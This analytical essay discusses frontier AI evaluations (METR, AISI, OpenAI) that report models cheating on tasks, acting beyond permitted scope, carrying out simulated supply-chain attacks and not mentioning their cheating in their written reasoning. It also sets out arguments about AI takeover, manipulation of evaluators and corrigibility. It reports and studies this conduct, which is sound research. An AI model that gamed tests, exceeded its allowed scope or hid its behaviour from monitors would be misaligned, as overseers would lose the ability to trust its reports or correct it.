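METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any public model it had run with the same agent software, but gave no percentage (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is about 11 hours if cheats count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if METR discards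 them. METR considers none of these figures reliable, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different pattern across models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tests in which each task has a defined scope and rules. Every model tested sometimes went beyond them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

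| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI sees no clear trend in cheating rates with capability, and suggests that training techniques affect the rate more. The differences may partly be due to chance, since GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The rates are minimums, because AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and it may have missed some.

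On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through something it depends on.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is more favourable, reporting that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI gives no rates for this claim, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement. The claim is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model may break fewer rules across a broad set of tests and still sometimes take a drastic action. For an operator with a thin catastrophe boundary, the rate of drastic actions matters more than the average over all rules.

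Rankings also change from test to test. In another review, AISI looked at 122 runs from its own testing in which agents might have gone beyond the permitted scope. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (43 runs reviewed) and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs reviewed). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so Mythos 5's total is closer to one event than to 17 separate ones.

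### Capability, training pressure and propensity

These comparisons can't settle whether capability itself makes systems break approximate rules, because successive models differ in several ways at once. A newer model is usually more capable, meaning it can find more exploits and carry out harder ones. Its developer may also have trained it harder on automatically scored tasks, making any exploit that raised the score more common. This training pressure is the optimization strength that the theorems are about. Models also differ in propensity, the tendency to use an exploit they have found, which developers try to reduce with safety training.

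An observed rate mixes these together. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Finds a workable exploit | Uses it once found | Observed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer, with better safety training | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Newer, with the old propensity | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The first two models have the same rate because the second, though four times as able to cheat, is much better behaved. If the same thing explains AISI's flat trend, safety training is working, but a failure of that training would be more dangerous than before. The trend could equally be flat because neither ability nor behavior changed. Published rates don't distinguish these cases, and developers seldom disclose how much optimization went into a model.

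On ordinary tests, a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat, so cheating may fall as capability rises even if the propensity to cheat stays the same. *ImpossibleBench* removes this effect by leaving no honest way to pass. But it can't separate the effect of a model's skill from that of its training history, because the models it compares came from different training runs.

An experiment could isolate optimization strength by training one model against the same flawed score for different lengths of time, then testing every version with the same instructions. Gao and colleagues did this with reward models and ordinary answers. Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and varied the agent's abilities, but in small simulated worlds. None of the frontier-model evaluations described here reports how far training moved the model from its base distribution, so their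 rates can't be plotted against optimization strength in bits.

Cheating can also be hard to detect, which makes falling rates harder to interpret. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and that when asked about it they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the company's measure of metagaming (reasoning about how the model is being graded or monitored) currently covers only the model's written chain of thought. A model that reasons less in writing would score better on this measure without behaving any better.

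METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer such failures, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Telling that apart from real improvement would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testing before release doesn't give.

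## Whether a strong system can supply the missing knowledge itself

A model that hid its cheating from METR or OpenAI would have to know quite well what its overseers object to. This suggests a hopeful reply to the claim that a stronger search needs a more exact target. The abilities that make a system good at searching also make it good at predicting what people care about, so the designer may have less to write down as systems get stronger. Yudkowsky's position is compatible with the first part of this reply, since he grants that a powerful AI may understand human values.

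### What a system knows and what it pursues

Suppose the grid operator asks a capable language model how people would react if the utility deleted remote villages from the customer register and left them without power in winter. The model correctly answers that they would be horrified. The operator then has the same model choose plans by forecast outage minutes per registered customer. The model still picks the plan that deletes the villages, even though it could give the same answer again, because nothing in the forecast depends on that answer. The knowledge can even do harm, since a system that predicts complaints well can delete the villages in the week when the fewest people will notice.

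The information bound on a maximizer's target reflects this distinction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the agent knows its environment perfectly and the bound still applies, because it measures only the information about true value that the proxy contains. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe this quantity as the bits required from the designer, which fits their model because everything the proxy contains about true value comes through the designer's message. But the quantity is mutual information, which depends only on how closely the proxy and true value are related, whatever the source of that relation. So bits that reach the target from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, count as much as bits from a designer's labels.

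Human text could supply many of the missing bits. The toy case with a million groups of outcomes needed about 4 million bits. Ten terabytes of text is 80 trillion bits, so the text would contain enough if one bit in 20 million gave the model new information about what people value. The designer would then only have to connect that knowledge to the target. If one of the model's billion concepts is the right one, picking it out takes about 30 bits, and the designer doesn't have to specify the millions of bits the model has already learned.

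The designer may pick a neighbouring concept by mistake. Nearly every plan an engineer would write gets the same verdict under "what people value" as under "what raters approve of", so the designer can't use ratings of such plans to distinguish the two. If 1,000 concepts fit all the ratings equally well, the designer needs only about 10 more bits to identify the right one, but another million ratings of the same kind will not provide them. Only ratings of plans on which the concepts differ can, and those are mostly plans that nobody has thought of. A capable system could help by proposing some, provided that it reports them honestly.

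In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity shortly before joining Anthropic. He also sees a reason to expect less alien motivations. Natural selection could not aim human motives directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, however, learns what honesty and harm mean during pretraining, before its developers try to shape its motives, so later training can use those concepts. He grants that a system can have a concept without being moved by it.

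### Targets that the system learns in use

The designer also needs far fewer bits if the target doesn't have to be finished in advance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that the designer could correct the agent while watching it work, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The agent might also learn what the designer wants directly from its surroundings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that serves a given goal. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same payoff, which is true value as the person sees it, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible account of value and updates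 these probabilities as the person acts. Its payoff depends on true value and not on its best guess, so it can gain by asking before it acts.

Suppose the grid AI is considering night-time power cuts in the villages so that crews can rebuild the lines quickly. The cuts are worth 5 if the operator finds them acceptable and −100 if not. Trimming trees is worth 2 either way, and asking the operator subtracts 0.1.

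| Chance that the cuts are unacceptable | Make the cuts | Trim trees | Ask, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.50 | 2 | 4.60 |
| 1% | 3.95 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.05% | 4.95 | 2 | 4.90 |

The system asks whenever the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. Nobody had to list night-time cuts as a forbidden outcome, because the system chose a single question that served the same purpose. A more capable system would guess better and need to ask less often, so the designer's share of the work shrinks as capability grows.

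In the last row the system goes ahead without asking, which is fine only if its confidence is justified. It now relies on its starting probabilities and its assumptions about how people's answers reflect their values, instead of on the proxy, and the designer can get these wrong in the same ways as the proxy. If the true account of value starts with zero probability, no answer can raise that probability.

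Carlsmith adds that a system kept safe by its uncertainty has a reason to remove that uncertainty, perhaps by means that people would resist, such as scanning their brains. Once the uncertainty is gone, the system no longer has a reason to defer. If staff order a halt when the system is already confident, it treats the order only as more evidence, which may be too weak to change its choice.

Learning from feedback can also fit a system's motives too closely to its reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers this problem in a future, somewhat brain-like AI whose motives training keeps adjusting. If human feedback is part of the reward, the system may come to force people to give it favorable feedback. In the cooperative game, a person's answer is only evidence about the payoff, so the system gains nothing by extorting one, but a developer has to train a real system to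 treat feedback as evidence rather than as the payoff itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy. As Neth describes it, their scheme first measures each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true value changes when that feature gets a little more of the resource. The proxy includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity at the time, and all other features stay fixed. The system therefore moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most, and the pair of features changes as conditions change.

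The scheme works well on the earlier grid with three features and the same resource limit. Suppose the grid starts with nearly all its resources spent on x, the average customer's supply.

| Proxy in use | x | y | z | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 4.00 | 1.58 | 0.00 | 5.58 |
| x + z | 3.09 | 1.58 | 3.09 | 7.76 |
| x + y | 2.52 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 8.13 |
| x + z | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.83 | 8.19 |

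The scheme comes close to the best possible total of 8.21, although each proxy leaves out a feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their scheme reaches the best state if compactness holds, so anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get will find the same weakness in this result as in their second theorem.

Neth replies that the scheme requires measuring the things the proxy was meant to replace, which would leave little need for a proxy. The designer must be able to measure every feature, because any of them may enter the proxy, and must know how true value responds to each one. The designer must also hold fixed the features the proxy leaves out, which is hard if nobody can measure them. But Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes helps, as in his chill optimization.

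This reply is strongest when people have to measure the sensitivities themselves. A capable system might estimate them from what it knows about people, and the scheme needs only to find the highest and lowest. But if that system also benefits from a high score, the search can exploit its estimates too. The operator would need a separate estimator, or some reason to trust this one.

Neth also doubts that learning people's preferences avoids the problem. According to the representation theorems of decision theory, someone whose preferences obey certain axioms, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, chooses as though maximizing some utility function. Learning the preferences therefore gives the same information as learning the function, and he thinks neither is easier than building a proxy. But the theorems don't establish how much of that information a designer has to supply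 when the learner has already read most of what people have written.

### Values that steer the search

A system that asks for approval might be aiming for the approval itself. Alex Turner's 2022 argument about this possibility uses the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about plans she would rate as hard work, or about working hard. If he cares about her ratings, he gains from any plan that fools her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he could think of. If he cares about working hard, fooling her gains him nothing, because it gets no work done.

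Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a system as capable as the one it judges. He concluded that designers should stop building systems that aim for high evaluations and not expect any system's values to withstand a search over all possible plans.

Turner holds that ordinary values never face such a search. A liking for candy consists of perhaps thousands of small influences on behaviour, set off by hunger or the sight of a sweet shop, and a person who lost a few of them would still like candy. These influences help decide which plans the person thinks about. An agent that likes candy and can predict where a line of thought will lead therefore avoids thoughts that would trick it, because being tricked wouldn't get it candy. People still make mistakes, such as dropping the best of three research projects because of a bad mood, but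 Turner expects these mistakes to be small because nothing is searching for them.

Suppose one of the grid AI's thousand draft plans includes a forged report that every hospital has backup power. A system that seeks a high safety rating picks this plan if the forgery is good enough. A system that cares whether the hospitals have power rejects the plan if it notices the forgery, and a more capable system will notice more forgeries. Its knowledge can therefore correct errors in how it judges plans, but can't fill a gap in what it cares about. A system that doesn't care what happens to remote villages can foresee exactly what a plan will do to them and still choose it.

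Jeremy Gillen objected that any useful agent has to do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal evaluator, and that Turner had offered no concrete alternative. Turner answered that an agent can use evaluations without aiming to make them high, and pointed to examples in his other writing. Gillen then agreed that he had misunderstood the argument's scope and said he would remove the passage.

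The objection still partly applies to one of those examples, an outline of an agent that makes diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, and accepts one if it predicts the change will lead to more diamonds. It stops when it can find no further improvement. If one change in five is an improvement, ten accepted changes take about 23 bits of optimization relative to ten random ones. The agent is selecting plans by a prediction that may be wrong, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. As with any proxy, whether 23 bits do harm depends on the tail of the prediction errors. Turner says the outline leaves a lot out, and an agent that checks its own reasoning might catch some of these errors.

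One commenter objected more broadly that giving an AI exactly the right values may be as unrealistic as giving it a perfect overseer. If both attempts go wrong badly enough, the AI that seeks good evaluations manipulates its evaluator, and the AI that acts on its own values competes with people for resources. Turner replied that imperfect values don't imply disaster the way an imperfect evaluator does. For example, if one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school. He agrees that a superintelligent AI that cares about paperclips and not about people would be fatal if it optimized the whole future hard. He and his critics therefore disagree about how wrong a strong system's values can be before they lead to disaster.

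### Slightly wrong drives under strong search

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think a superintelligent system can tolerate almost no error in its values. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as follows. Current training methods produce AIs with many strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. The world that best satisfies those drives would be worthless to people. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, and it would do so.

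In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about everything people care about except music. That is no longer his main worry. He expects training to get some of the AI's values roughly right, but with the outcomes that maximize them being quite different from what the designers hoped for. This is extremal Goodhart in the AI's own motives, and better knowledge of human values would not fix it, because the AI could predict exactly how much people would hate the result and still pursue it.

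The book also argues that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it could always do a little better with more matter and energy. If each of 50 drives independently has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is. Carlsmith accepts that such a drive would give the AI some reason to seize power, but denies that this settles what it will do. The AI may also be averse to the necessary steps, or to the consequences of a failed attempt, and these aversions can outweigh one weak drive unless taking over involves almost no effort or risk. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it does.

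He accepts that optimizing extremely hard for a slightly wrong goal about the long-term future produces a world with almost no value, and that current methods would probably get such a goal slightly wrong. But he thinks an exactly right goal would not be safe in his sense either. An AI that cared about the future exactly as people do, and could easily take control, would probably do so because it could expect to manage things better than quarrelling humans. Even a perfect rich value target would therefore fail for a grid operator who counts losing control as a disaster.

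Carlsmith therefore wants AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He expects the motives behind this to be more robust to errors, because they concern actions rather than distant outcomes. An image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognize most cats in unfamiliar photographs, though the image it would rate most cat-like of all possible images might look nothing like a cat. He imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. It might still refuse to lie to gain power, just as two honest people can disagree about contrived examples and both be trustworthy.

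An AI that tried to be as honest as possible by a mistaken standard of honesty would not obviously try to take over the world. Power helps with almost any goal about the future, but it doesn't generally make an action more honest. A wrong standard for actions may therefore produce odd behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour.

The cat comparison works as long as nothing is searching for pictures that fool the classifier. Carlsmith concedes that people will want AIs that work towards long-term results, and that a rule against breaking the law obstructs an AI that has been told to make money for ten years. The most profitable plans may then be the ones that get past the rule, which is the worst case for a boundary. He calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour and considers it one of the two biggest difficulties with his approach. The other is choosing the rule's weight,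 because the AI overrides a rule that is too light when the stakes are high, and a rule that is too heavy makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

He has a partial answer. If the AI pursues profit only because it has been instructed to, then the same motive produces both the search and the limits on it. When that motive breaks down in a strange situation, the pursuit of profit may break down too, leaving the AI useless but harmless. One reader of the essay doubted that training would produce such an AI, and expected the main search to aim at results, with rules added around it that a clever enough system would get around.

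Carlsmith also suggests using the system's own understanding, perhaps by instructing it to behave "corrigibly". That one word picks out a concept, as the 30 bits do. An AI that can follow this instruction could probably also follow one to pursue "goodness", but he thinks an AI optimizing the whole future for goodness would need a much more exact concept.

To make their case against this kind of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that corrigibility is fragile in the way they think goals are. Carlsmith asks for an argument that if one set of standards keeps an AI safe, a slightly different set that produces the same behaviour in training will probably lead it to seize power, not just to behave imperfectly somewhere. The argument would also have to fit the evidence that present systems often behave acceptably in situations that training did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that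 a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid much of that shift by raising a system's capability only where it has no chance to go rogue, then testing it at its new level before giving it more dangerous work.

Carlsmith would have to show that the standards hold often enough under search. Suppose an AI meets 10,000 real opportunities to take control, and its developers will accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000. It can then fail at most about once in 10 million opportunities. Confirming that at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million realistic trials without a failure, and the AI would have to behave the same way when it had reason to think a trial was real. Image classifiers do not have to meet such a standard, and Carlsmith says that requirements for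 AIs that might destroy the world should be radically higher. He also regards an AI that fakes good behaviour during tests as a serious and separate danger.

The evidence since Carlsmith's essay is inconclusive. He hoped that future AIs would follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, but the models AISI tested in 2026 attempted to cheat far more often than a catastrophe boundary could allow. However, they broke rules to finish the tasks they had been given, which fits his observation that AIs so far have mostly misbehaved in pursuit of goals people can recognize, not strange long-term goals of their own.

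The two sides disagree least about the strongest systems. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power, and he wants developers to avoid having to do so. His optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to take control and whose work people could still check. He would use these systems to find a more controllable way to build their successors.
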